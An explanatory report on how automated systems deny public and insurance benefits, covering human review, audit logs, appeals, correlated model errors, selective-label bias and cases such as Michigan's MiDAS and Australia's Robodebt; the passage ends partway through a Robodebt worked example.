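# Human review, audit logs and appeals for automated benefit denials, and how bias at scale can go unseen

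## What is an automated benefit denial, and how is it meant to be kept in check?

In an automated benefit denial, software decides or recommends that a benefit be refused, cut or ended. The benefit may be public, such as unemployment pay, food aid or Medicaid (US health coverage for people with low incomes), or it may be treatment under a private health insurance policy. Clerks, caseworkers and nurses long handled adjudication, the work of deciding whether a claim meets the rules for a benefit. Software now does part of it at most large US health insurers and in some state and county welfare agencies. This software ranges from fixed rules that people wrote years ago, to machine learning, in which a computer derives its own rules from past cases, to language models that read medical records.

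### One request, from clinic to appeal

Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle rancher in Oklahoma, drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection for back pain. Medicare, the federal health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, pays for it. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that on one of these trips, in February 2026, Curry learned that the injection now needed approval in advance. He came back about a month later to get the injection. The clinic then asked him to make another visit to fill in a form, and he has not gone.

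Curry had encountered prior authorization, the approval a patient or doctor must get from an insurer before a treatment. Traditional Medicare had mostly not required it, but in January 2026 it began a pilot in six states, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, in which private technology companies use AI to review requests for 13 services. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explains the request process in the pilot's official notice, *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025).

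The clinic sends the request and supporting records to the technology company, directly or through Medicare's regional contractor. The company either affirms the request or refuses it, and it must give a detailed reason for a refusal. The clinic can then resubmit as often as it likes and ask to speak with a reviewing clinician. It can also go ahead with the treatment and bill Medicare anyway. The contractor will then deny the claim, and only that denial can be formally appealed. So a patient who gives up after the first refusal legally has no denial to appeal. If a clinic skips the request, its claim is reviewed before payment.

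Software can enter this path at several points, including early on, when the documents are read. According to TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model*, Genzeon, one of the pilot's companies, uses simple bots for intake and AI to summarize clinical records, compare them with guidelines and sort cases by complexity, with people overseeing the result. If a summary leaves out a treatment the patient has already tried, every later step is based on the wrong facts.

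Next, a program applies fixed rules to check whether the request has the right codes and documents and meets the published criteria. Many refusals at this stage are procedural denials, made because somebody missed a form, an interview or a deadline, not because anyone found the person ineligible. Insurers are prone to issuing these denials because they cannot see the medical record itself. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) explains that insurers rely on summaries that non-clinical office staff often prepare.

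A welfare claim is more likely to be checked by data matching, which compares what the claimant declared with records in another database, such as the wages an employer reported. A mismatch may mean fraud, but it may also mean that the two records cover different weeks or that two people share a name.

Other programs make predictions. A risk score uses the outcomes of past claims to estimate how likely a claim is to be fraudulent or ineligible. A length-of-care model estimates when a patient will be ready to leave a rehabilitation hospital, and an insurer that stops paying on that date is using the estimate to end coverage. Michelle Mello and three Stanford colleagues, whose research the Stanford article summarizes, point out that such tools rarely have data on whether anyone at home can look after the patient.

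### Deciding, recommending, selecting

The same score can have different consequences depending on how the organization uses it. An automated system decides if its output takes effect without a person's involvement, recommends if a person must sign off, and selects if it only picks which cases an investigator will open. A selected claimant may still be affected immediately if payment stops during the investigation.

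Insurers and Medicare both say that their systems may approve requests automatically but that only a person may deny them, a design known as approve-only automation. CMS states that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation for non-payment in the pilot. In *AI & Health Insurance*, Motter (2025) told state legislators on behalf of AHIP, the insurers' trade association, that health plans may automate approvals but do not use algorithms to deny requests on clinical grounds.

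A survey by state insurance regulators mostly supports this. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) reports answers from 93 insurers, 76 of which sell individual health plans. Of those 76, 52 were using or considering AI to approve prior authorization requests, and nine were using or considering it to deny them. This need not contradict AHIP, because some of the nine may only have been exploring the idea, and some denials rest on non-clinical grounds such as a lapsed policy. For fraud, 38 of the 76 were using or considering AI that selects suspicious claims and refers them onward, and 29 were using or considering AI that automatically clears non-fraudulent claims.

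The effectiveness of human sign-off depends on what the reviewer does with the recommendation. A clinician's sign-off formally counts as human review whether they open the record or just click "confirm".

### Two kinds of mistake

A wrongful denial refuses, cuts or ends benefits for someone who was eligible, while a wrongful award approves or pays benefits for someone who was not. Any system that turns a score into a yes or no needs a threshold, and moving it to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

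A hypothetical agency receives 1,000 claims, 900 from eligible people and 100 from ineligible ones. Its software gives each claim a score from 0 to 100, where higher means more suspicious, and the agency denies every claim that scores above a cut-off.

| Refuse above | Ineligible claims refused | Wrongful awards | Wrongful denials | Share of denials that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | 60 | 9 | 18% |
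| 70 | 70 | 30 | 45 | 39% |
| 50 | 90 | 10 | 180 | 67% |

Lowering the cut-off from 70 to 50 stops 20 more wrongful awards but refuses 135 more eligible people. That is worthwhile only if a wrongful award is at least 6.75 times as bad as a wrongful denial (135 ÷ 20). At the lowest cut-off, the software catches nine in ten ineligible claims, yet two in three refusals are mistakes, because eligible people are so much more numerous that even a modest error rate among them produces more wrongful refusals than correct ones. A better model or better data can reduce both kinds of error, whereas moving the cut-off reduces one only by increasing the other.

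An agency that bears no consequences for wrongful denials has an incentive to keep lowering the cut-off for denying claims. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) traces six state and county systems and treats whether the agency bears the consequences of its errors as the deciding feature of welfare software. Los Angeles County predicts who is at risk of homelessness in order to help them, so a false alarm means the county helps someone who didn't need it. Michigan's unemployment system looked for fraud, and claimants bore the consequences of its false alarms. Dedyaev chose the six cases to identify a mechanism, so they cannot show how common either arrangement is.

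The pilot also produced a real example of an extreme threshold. About a month before launch, Innovaccer, the company assigned to Ohio, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. The exchange appears in records obtained through a lawsuit and published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Approving every request prevents wrongful denials but also grants every request that should have been denied.

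### Who uses these systems, and why

Adoption figures depend on the question asked. In the regulators' survey, 84% of insurers already used AI, and 92% used it, planned to use it, or planned to explore it. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) reports that 68% (52 of 76 companies) were using or exploring AI for prior authorization approvals. Yet only 29% had prior authorization models in production, the lowest share of the ten areas surveyed, compared with 62% for claims adjudication and 70% for fraud detection. The survey counted ordinary statistical regression as AI, and it covered individual, employer and student plans, not Medicare. It dates from May 2025 at the latest, so the 2026 numbers are probably higher.

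Public agencies that use automated systems are harder to count. Dedyaev's cases include fraud detection at New York's labor department and Medicaid managed care in Illinois. They also include child welfare tools in Pennsylvania and Washington State, which do not decide benefit claims in the ordinary sense.

The first argument for automation is that it helps reviewers handle the volume of requests. Most requests deserve approval, and a machine that clears the obvious ones leaves reviewers more time for the hard ones. Mello and colleagues accept this argument, though they worry about wrongful denials. Automation also shortens patients' waits. Some private Medicare plans told CMS that approval is almost instantaneous when the criteria are very clear. The pilot has not been that fast so far. CMS tells its companies to answer within 72 hours, but EFF's records include one request that had waited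 83 days.

Governments are most concerned with cost and fraud. CMS cites estimates that about a quarter of US health spending is waste, and it chose the pilot's services partly because of earlier reports of fraud and overuse. An older program that required approval for scheduled, non-emergency ambulance trips saved about $650 million over four years, and an evaluation found no harm to quality or access. This supports prior authorization for a narrow service, but doesn't show that AI makes the decisions well.

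Financial incentives also affect the threshold for refusal. The pilot's companies earn a share of the spending they avert, so they make money from refusals but not from approvals. To counter this, CMS does not pay for refusals that a claims appeal later overturns, and it adjusts payment for accuracy and timeliness. According to EFF, however, a low quality score cuts a company's payment by only 5 to 10%.

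### How many decisions

The best count of denials is for Medicare Advantage, the private form of Medicare, which covered 33 million people in 2024. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, uses data that insurers must send to CMS. Insurers made 52.8 million prior authorization decisions that year, about 1.7 per member, and denied 4.1 million, or 7.7%, in full or in part. Nearly three-quarters of the denials were full. The rest were partial, as when an insurer approves 10 of 14 therapy sessions.

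Denial rates ranged from 4.2% at Elevance to 12.8% at UnitedHealth, but each insurer issued about 13 denials per 100 members, because Elevance handled 3.0 requests per member and UnitedHealth 1.0. An insurer that requires approval for routine care will approve most of those requests and report a low denial rate, so the rate alone doesn't show how strict an insurer is.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) finds that in 2025 large insurers denied 12% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, 14% in Medicaid managed care and 18% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. These averages are weighted by enrollment and exclude smaller insurers and urgent requests, so they are not comparable with the earlier figures, and the difference between 7.7% and 12% is not a one-year rise.

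Traditional Medicare reviewed only about 628,000 requests in fiscal 2024 and denied 22.9% of them. In the pilot's first three months, two companies denied more than 20,000 requests, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. Clinics can resubmit without limit, so 20,000 denied requests may represent fewer than 20,000 patients. CMS picked services it already suspected of overuse, but it is hard to explain a denial rate above one half by that alone.

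None of these figures separates decisions made by software from those made by people, so the public can't tell how many denials began with a machine. A bill before Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approve or deny using technology.

### Three safeguards

In human review, a person, the "human in the loop", can change the machine's output before it takes effect. Escalation means sending a case to that person under a stated rule. The rule may cover every proposed denial, as in approve-only automation, or only low-explainability cases, in which the system cannot produce a specific, checkable reason for its output. Human review is meant to stop individual wrongful denials before they do harm, especially where the machine lacked a fact that a phone call would have supplied. It does little about wrongful awards in an approve-only design, because nobody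 reviews the approvals. Mello and colleagues doubt that insurers' reviewers always have the time, expertise and incentives to do the job.

A log records the data that went into each decision, the version of the rule or model used, the output, and who confirmed it and when. In a tamper-evident log, anyone who later changes or deletes an entry leaves a detectable trace. A log does not stop a denial when it is made, but it helps investigators find correlated error, the same mistake repeated across many cases because one model or rule decides them all. Once a single wrong decision comes to light, they can use the log to find the others that the same version produced, including wrongful awards. In the regulators' survey, 74% of companies said they had adopted practices for secure and robust AI in prior authorization, a category that includes "decision traceability". Because the category is broad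 and the companies were reporting on themselves, the figure does not show whether their records would hold up in a dispute.

An appeal lets the person refused, or their doctor, demand a new decision. It is meant to correct wrongful denials that other checks missed, and it has an advantage over internal checks because the person appealing knows the facts of the case and wants them heard. Dedyaev calls it the only built-in way to reverse an automated mistake and argues that a working appeals process makes an agency bear some of the consequences of its errors, which would raise the threshold again. But each appeal corrects only one case, and most people who are refused do not appeal. Appeals also rarely correct wrongful approvals, because people who receive money they were not owed seldom complain.

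## How can a biased model deny eligible people without anyone noticing?

Here, a model is biased if it wrongly denies eligible people in one group more often than those in others. This bias can persist even when an agency publishes its statistics and answers appeals, because neither the statistics nor the appeals show which denials were wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency receives 1,200,000 claims a year, 1,000,000 of them from eligible people. People with two surnames, whose wage records often list only one, file 5% of both the eligible and ineligible claims. The software wrongly denies 12% of eligible claimants in this group and 2% of other eligible claimants. For simplicity, assume that it correctly denies every ineligible claim and that only wrongly denied people appeal. In this example, 2% of the wrongly denied people in the group would appeal, compared with 10% of those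 outside it.

| | Two surnames | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 60,000 | 1,140,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Eligible claims | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongful denials | 6,000 | 19,000 | 25,000 |
| Correct denials | 10,000 | 190,000 | 200,000 |
| Denial rate | 26.7% | 18.3% | 18.8% |
| Share of denials that are wrong | 37.5% | 9.1% | 11.1% |
| Appeals | 120 | 1,900 | 2,020 |

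A manager who tracks the overall denial rate sees 18.8%. If the software's error rate for the group had been 2%, as it was for everyone else, the overall rate would have been 18.3%. A seasonal change in who applies could produce a difference that small, but here it represents 5,000 additional wrongful denials.

Appeals are even less useful for detecting the bias. The group receives 24% of the wrongful denials (6,000 of 25,000) but files only 5.9% of the appeals (120 of 2,020). That is close to its 5% share of claimants, so an agency that checked its appeals for signs of bias would find almost none.

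If the agency had recorded which applicants have two surnames, it could see that it denied 26.7% of them and 18.3% of other applicants. But a higher denial rate does not prove bias, because the group might include a larger share of ineligible applicants. If 25% of its claims were ineligible instead of 17%, software with the ordinary 2% error rate would produce about the same denial rate. The agency can't rule this out because it doesn't know which of the people it refused were eligible.

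### The same mistake many times over

Human officials also refuse eligible people, perhaps more often than software does, but their mistakes are more scattered. If 500 caseworkers had produced the 25,000 wrongful denials, at 50 each, one might have been too strict about late forms while another misread payslips. A claimant who reapplied would probably get a different caseworker and might get a different answer, and a supervisor who compared two similar files could notice the inconsistency. Software applies one rule to every file. A claimant with two surnames gets the same wrong answer each time, and the supervisor sees consistent results across similar files, which looks like good practice. Such correlated errors are a large part of how systems like Australia's Robodebt, one of 30 government benefits cases listed in *Beyond Explanation* (2026), could harm so many people.

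*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made when forecasting events. Across 568 questions, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together. For people in a forecasting crowd, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasting differs from deciding claims, and caseworkers who share a manual and an office are probably more alike than strangers in a crowd, but the gap between the models and the crowd is large.

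An agency might hope to catch mistakes by having a second model check the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both get it wrong. If two models make a certain kind of mistake at rates p₁ and p₂, and their mistakes have correlation ρ, the share of cases in which both make it is:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

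The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from the models failing on the same cases. Suppose each model wrongly refuses 10% of eligible people. If their errors are unrelated, both refuse the same person in only 1% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 4.2%, so the second model fails to catch 42% of the first model's wrongful denials.

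Using models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false statements, reading each model's classification from its internal states. Pairing models across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, which in the example above would cut shared mistakes only from 4.2% to 3.3%. In the tests, both models classified 8.9% of false statements as true in cross-family pairs, compared with 9.8% in same-family pairs. With a second way of reading the internal states, cross-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

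A vote among many models does not solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal questions, a task closer to adjudication. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

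Shared training data is one likely cause. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) warn that rival developers will end up with similar software because good data is expensive and few datasets are available. They cite a finding that developers of clinical AI relied disproportionately on patient data from California, Massachusetts and New York, and used little or none from the other 47 states.

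### Nobody learns whether a refused person was eligible

An agency usually has no record of which refused applicants were actually eligible, so it can't compare the software's refusals with the correct decisions. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome, or "label", is visible only for people whom an earlier decision selected. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) retells the classic example, in which a court finds out whether a defendant would reoffend on bail only if the judge grants bail. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the difficulty as having to judge a new system with data that the old one produced.

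When a benefits agency refuses someone who was eligible, that person often gives up, and the case stays in the files as a correct refusal. A later audit or an employer's wage report may reveal payments to people who were not eligible. The mistakes an agency knows about are therefore mostly wrongful awards, and if it adjusts its software to avoid them, the software will tend to become stricter.

Selective labels can also make a fairness test useless. One common test, equality of opportunity, compares the share of eligible people in each group who get approved. In the worked example, those shares are 88% for people with two surnames and 98% for everyone else. But if the agency can confirm eligibility only for people it approved, it will find that it approved 100% of the known eligible people in both groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves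 that this test always finds a gap of zero when run only on approved people, however large the true gap is.

Guessing whether refused people were eligible can also mislead the agency. Suppose 83.3% of claims are eligible both among people with two surnames and among everyone else, but the agency counts everyone it refused as ineligible. Its records would show eligibility rates of 73.3% for people with two surnames and 81.7% for everyone else. The software's mistakes would look like a real difference in eligibility between the groups. Valdrighi and colleagues show how to calculate this distortion by multiplying each group's refusal rate by the average error in the guesses about its refused people, then taking the difference between the groups. The agency can't do this calculation directly because it doesn't know how wrong its guesses are.

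Retraining on the software's own results makes the gap in the data permanent. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example of a model that accepts only one type of applicant. The next round of data contains only that type, all with good outcomes, so nothing in it could expose a mistake about the people the model rejected. Lenders face this problem in practice when they test credit software on approved applicants. According to research summarized in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, such tests misrepresent both the software's accuracy and its fairness for applicants as a whole.

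### Past decisions and stand-ins for need

Because outcomes are missing, some developers train software to predict what a caseworker would have decided, so it learns caseworkers' past mistakes as well. If the agency in the example trained a new model on last year's files, the training data would label the 6,000 wrongful denials of people with two surnames as correct, and the new model would score well by repeating them.

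*Better Together?* (2025) acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly found historical bias in algorithms trained this way. In its own field experiment, though, child protection workers had an algorithm to support them, and in most cases the researchers could rule out that the tool had widened gaps by ethnicity, gender or socioeconomic status. This is good evidence that such tools need not widen existing gaps, at least when people still make the decisions, but it doesn't show that those gaps are fair.

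Other developers train software on a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what they want to know. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known example, a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million people a year. The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developer had trained it to predict medical costs. Sicker people cost more on average, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because poverty, distrust and discrimination reduced the care they received.

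As a result, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic enrollment, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. When the researchers simulated an algorithm without this gap, the Black share of automatically enrolled patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The developer had left race out of the data, but the algorithm was still a poor guide to illness because it predicted costs. An ordinary accuracy check would have found little wrong, since the algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were about $35,500 for Black patients and $34,100 for White patients.

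Doctors had a say in who enrolled but barely changed the result, since 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black, against 18.3% in a simulation that followed the scores alone. Changing what the algorithm predicted had a much larger effect. When the researchers trained their own versions, the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black if the algorithm predicted total cost and 26.7% if it predicted active chronic conditions. A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, needed only 1,024 patients to identify the least biased prediction target, so this type of mistake may take little data to find once somebody looks for it.

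That algorithm selected patients for extra help, so those it passed over never got a refusal. The same mistake could easily lead to denials. For example, some past patients may have left rehabilitation early because they could not afford to stay. If an insurer relied on a model trained on their records to predict length of care, it could end coverage too early for similar patients.

A proxy can indicate a person's group as well as their need. For example, a surname or postcode may let software treat ethnic groups differently even after the developer has removed ethnicity from the data.

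*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) recounts an audit of a national child-welfare system in Latin America that had a similar problem with its target. The system scored children using 280 variables and data on 3.9 million of them. It predicted which children would enter a separation program, although the institutions behind it described it as a way to prevent harm. Many children suffer serious harm without entering a program, because the programs are full, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them. The headline performance figure was also misleading. Only about 3 in 1,000 children entered a program, so a model that flagged nobody would be right 99.7% of the time. The auditors also found systematic differences between groups. They delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that had commissioned it never published it.

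### Averages that hide small groups

Even an organization that checks for bias can miss it by comparing groups that are too broad. In *Applied and Filtered* (2026), Galdón-Clavell audits Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff use commercial search software to shortlist job seekers. Across about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, men and women did equally well overall. But for mid-salary jobs, women's shortlisting rate was only 79% of men's, and women aged 46 to 55 were also at a clear disadvantage. Non-binary candidates' rate was 30% of men's, though this rests on only 285 records. People aged 55 and over were missing from the records, despite making up 15.6% of the city's labor force. Nobody recorded which candidates the software had left out of its search results, so the agency couldn't tell whether the software was overlooking some groups.

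Galdón-Clavell uses a benchmark from US employment guidelines, under which a group may be at a disadvantage if its selection rate is less than 80% of that of the group with the highest rate. The software in the worked example would pass because it approves 73.3% of claims from people with two surnames and 81.7% of all others, a ratio of 0.90. Yet it is six times as likely to wrongly deny an eligible person with two surnames as any other eligible person. Because approvals are common in both groups, even a large difference in how often a rare mistake happens has little effect on the ratio.

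As an agency compares smaller groups, random variation soon makes the results harder to interpret. Six characteristics with four categories each make 4,096 combinations, or about 293 of the agency's claims per combination if spread evenly. At the 2% error rate, each combination would have about five wrongful denials. Ten in one combination would suggest that its error rate had doubled, but chance alone would produce ten or more in roughly a hundred combinations. This also assumes that the agency already knows which denials were wrong. Creel and Hellman point out that one established method for auditing subgroups ignores mistakes about groups below a minimum size.

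### One file and one letter at a time

People who work with a system every day may not see its overall pattern of mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians had used it routinely without recognizing how badly it performed, because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

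A claimant sees far less than a clinician does. In the worked example, 37.5% of the refusals sent to people with two surnames are wrong. These people would have good reason to suspect the software if they could compare their letters, but each sees only their own. The reason given in it is probably a mismatch in wage records, with nothing about surnames. Some will assume they made a mistake on the form. Local offices and legal aid lawyers can't see much more. If the group's 120 appeals a year were spread evenly across 50 offices, each would handle two or three.

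### Is uniform exclusion worse than scattered error?

Creel, a philosopher, and Hellman, a legal scholar, argue that uniform decisions can themselves be a moral problem. They accept that a hiring manager who rejects applicants for a silly reason is foolish but doesn't wrong them, because people have no general right to a sensible hiring decision. But when many employers use the same software, or different software trained on the same data, the same people lose opportunities across a whole sector. They argue that a harm that large needs a justification, which an arbitrary criterion can't provide. Equal error rates between groups would not be enough, since the software could still make its errors on the same individuals every time.

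Creel and Hellman's opening concession doesn't apply to benefits. They limit it to areas where nobody has set specific criteria, and they accept that other rights can make even a single arbitrary decision wrong. Benefit programs do set criteria, and a person who meets them has a claim to the benefit, so denying that person even once is wrong, whether a human or a machine decides. Uniformity makes a wrongful denial harder to escape, because there is often only one agency to apply to, and a person who applies again faces the same software.

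Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think that the worry about shared algorithms excluding people is mostly mistaken. If three people apply for two jobs, one will go without whether or not the employers share an algorithm, though sharing may change which one. They acknowledge that separate algorithms would let more people in if employers hired everyone above a fixed score, but they dismiss that possibility for hiring because it assumes extra jobs. Many benefits do work roughly that way, however, since one person's unemployment pay doesn't use up another's. Their argument is therefore much weaker for benefits, except in programs with a capped budget or a waiting list.

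A hiring simulation suggests how large the effect of shared judgments could be. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank résumés, about 20% got none. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes measuring uniform exclusion by dividing the observed rate of rejection everywhere by the expected rate, which gives a ratio of about 60 here. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, though, and the models were right to agree about them.

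Uniformity has advantages. Scattered errors also give ineligible people more chances. If each official has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a certain claim, a person who tries three officials has a 27% chance of success. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when all results come from one algorithm. An agency that discovers the surname problem can fix it for everyone at once, whereas fixing the same bias in 500 caseworkers would require retraining them. But the agency is unlikely to discover the problem when outcomes are missing and few people appeal.

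Creel and Hellman's preferred remedy is to keep several models that perform about equally well and pick one at random for each decision. For jobs and loans, this could spread opportunities with little loss of accuracy. It is harder to defend for benefits, because two people with identical claims could get different answers even though the rules entitle both to the money. It would also help less than they hoped if the models make the same mistakes.

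### What more accurate models change

Better models can prevent many wrongful denials. For example, a better model might match two wage records with different surnames to the same person. If every error rate in the worked example halved, 12,500 fewer eligible people would lose their benefit, but people with two surnames would still account for 24% of the wrongful denials. Improvement can also be uneven. If the error rate stayed at 12% for people with two surnames but fell from 2% to 1% for everyone else, wrongful denials would fall from 25,000 to 15,500 and overall accuracy would rise from 97.9% to 98.7%. The group's share of wrongful denials would rise from 24% to 39%.

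More accurate models also seem to have more mistakes in common. Kim and colleagues compared 71 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models were, the more often their mistakes matched, even when they came from different companies. Today's models are considerably more capable than those, so if the trend has continued, they share even more of their errors.

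Suppose two models check each claim and both improve, so that each wrongly refuses 5% of eligible people instead of 10%, but the correlation between their errors rises from 0.36 to 0.6. Under the formula from Gorbett and colleagues, the share of eligible people whom both models refuse falls from 4.2% to 3.1%. Fewer people are wrongly denied, but the second model is less likely to catch the wrongful denials that remain, because it now repeats 62% of the first model's wrongful denials, up from 42%.

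*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that decisions overall can get worse when organizations all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate for each of them. The proof concerns firms that compete to hire from the same pool, so it doesn't apply directly to benefits. The nearest equivalent may be an insurer and an outside reviewer that both rely on the same model, which leaves the reviewer with little new information to add.

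Accurate predictions don't prevent bias if the software predicts the wrong thing. Even a perfect forecast of medical costs would have ranked Black patients below equally sick White patients.

When there isn't enough money for everyone who qualifies, a group's chances also depend on the budget. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) finds that groups' relative access to a scarce service depends on how well the model ranks people and how many places are available. In its child-welfare data, one group had a 9.1% chance of selection under severe scarcity, and the other had a 3.2% chance. A model that passed a bias audit in a well-funded year could therefore produce a much wider gap after a budget cut, even if nobody changed the software.

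## What happened when automated systems wrongly refused or reclaimed benefits?

Many of the best-known failures involved no machine learning. In Michigan, Australia, Arkansas and the 2023 Medicaid renewals, people wrote a wrong or unlawful rule and software applied it to everyone. Idaho's home-care formula and a Dutch risk model used past data, though the worst of the Dutch harm came from a written rule. Only the Swedish and British cases mainly concern what a model learned. The evidence in those two cases is a measured difference between groups rather than a written rule that a lawyer can read and challenge.

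### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether claimants had committed fraud. The agency was short of money. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) explains that the agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that the state auditor had found it went more than three years without collecting fraud penalties. MiDAS also searched old claims in a six-year "look back" that reached those from 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

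The software looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. According to allegations that a federal appeals court summarized in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the software spread a worker's pay for a quarter evenly over every week in that quarter. Someone who worked for a month, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have hidden earnings. The agency sent questionnaires to online accounts that many former claimants no longer checked. If a claimant did not reply within ten days, the software could find them guilty of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that the state later acknowledged that no person had double-checked the software's conclusions.

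MiDAS accused about 40,000 people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Some of those accusations were correct, though people often cite the figure as the number falsely accused. The 93% error rate often quoted for MiDAS comes from a partial review that the state released in December 2016, and it applied to findings the computer had made (Associated Press, 2017). By early 2017, InsuranceNewsNet reported, the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false, with the review still under way.

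Robert Charette reported fuller results in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. The computer alone had made 40,195 fraud findings, of which 85% were wrong. Employees had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. That is about 34,000 false findings by the computer alone and 10,000 more with a person involved.

Judges noticed the problem within months. In the spring and early summer of 2014, Government Technology reports, claimants showed administrative law judges documents that disproved the fraud accusations. The agency already had these documents but had not considered them. It had also lost or corrupted some records when it moved them into the new system. In July 2014 one judge dismissed a fraud allegation and wrote that MiDAS had caused the mistaken notice. Such a ruling cleared only one claimant, and the agency kept using the software to accuse others for another year. The backlog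 of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to a state audit covered by FOX 17 (2016). Even in cases that did not involve fraud, judges sided with the agency only 21% of the time.

Fully automated findings ended in August 2015, after 23 months. That autumn, the agency said employees would start checking the computer's work. But a further audit, also reported by FOX 17 (2016), found that the agency still needed to explain its accusations better.

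Collections went on much longer. In January 2017 a federal judge ordered the state to suspend them. Bridge Michigan found that weeks later the state was still taking a quarter of the wages of Jason Doss, a Ford worker, after already taking more than $14,000 from him. By then, Carr writes, people had lost homes and cars, gone bankrupt and failed credit checks.

The state refunded money it had wrongly taken, but compensation for other losses took until January 2024. The Michigan Supreme Court first had to rule, in 2022, that claimants could seek damages (Michigan Public, 2022). The resulting $20 million settlement covered only people whose money or property the state first seized on or after March 9, 2015, six months before the lawsuit began. The lawyers listed about 8,100 eligible people, roughly a fifth of those accused through the automated system. Dedyaev contrasts the nine years this took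 with the single administrative decision that started the system.

### Robodebt and the arithmetic of averaging

Australia used a similar shortcut against about ten times as many people. From July 2015 to November 2019, after a short pilot, its Department of Human Services ran the debt-recovery scheme now known as Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the department took a person's annual pay from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference and demanded repayment if they could not.

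A hypothetical casual worker earns A$15,600 in a year. For 13 fortnights she earns A$1,200 a fortnight and claims nothing. For the other 13 she has no work, correctly reports zero earnings and receives a benefit of A$520 a fortnight. The income test in this example is close to the one in force in 2015. The first A$104 of fortnightly earnings has no effect on the benefit, the next A$150 reduces it by 50 cents per dollar, and anything above A$254 reduces it by 60 cents per dollar.

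Assumed earnings per fortnight: 15,600 ÷ 26 = A$600

Assumed overpayment per fortnight: (0.50 × 150) + (0.60 × 346) = A$282.60

Debt: 282.60 × 13 = A$3,673.80

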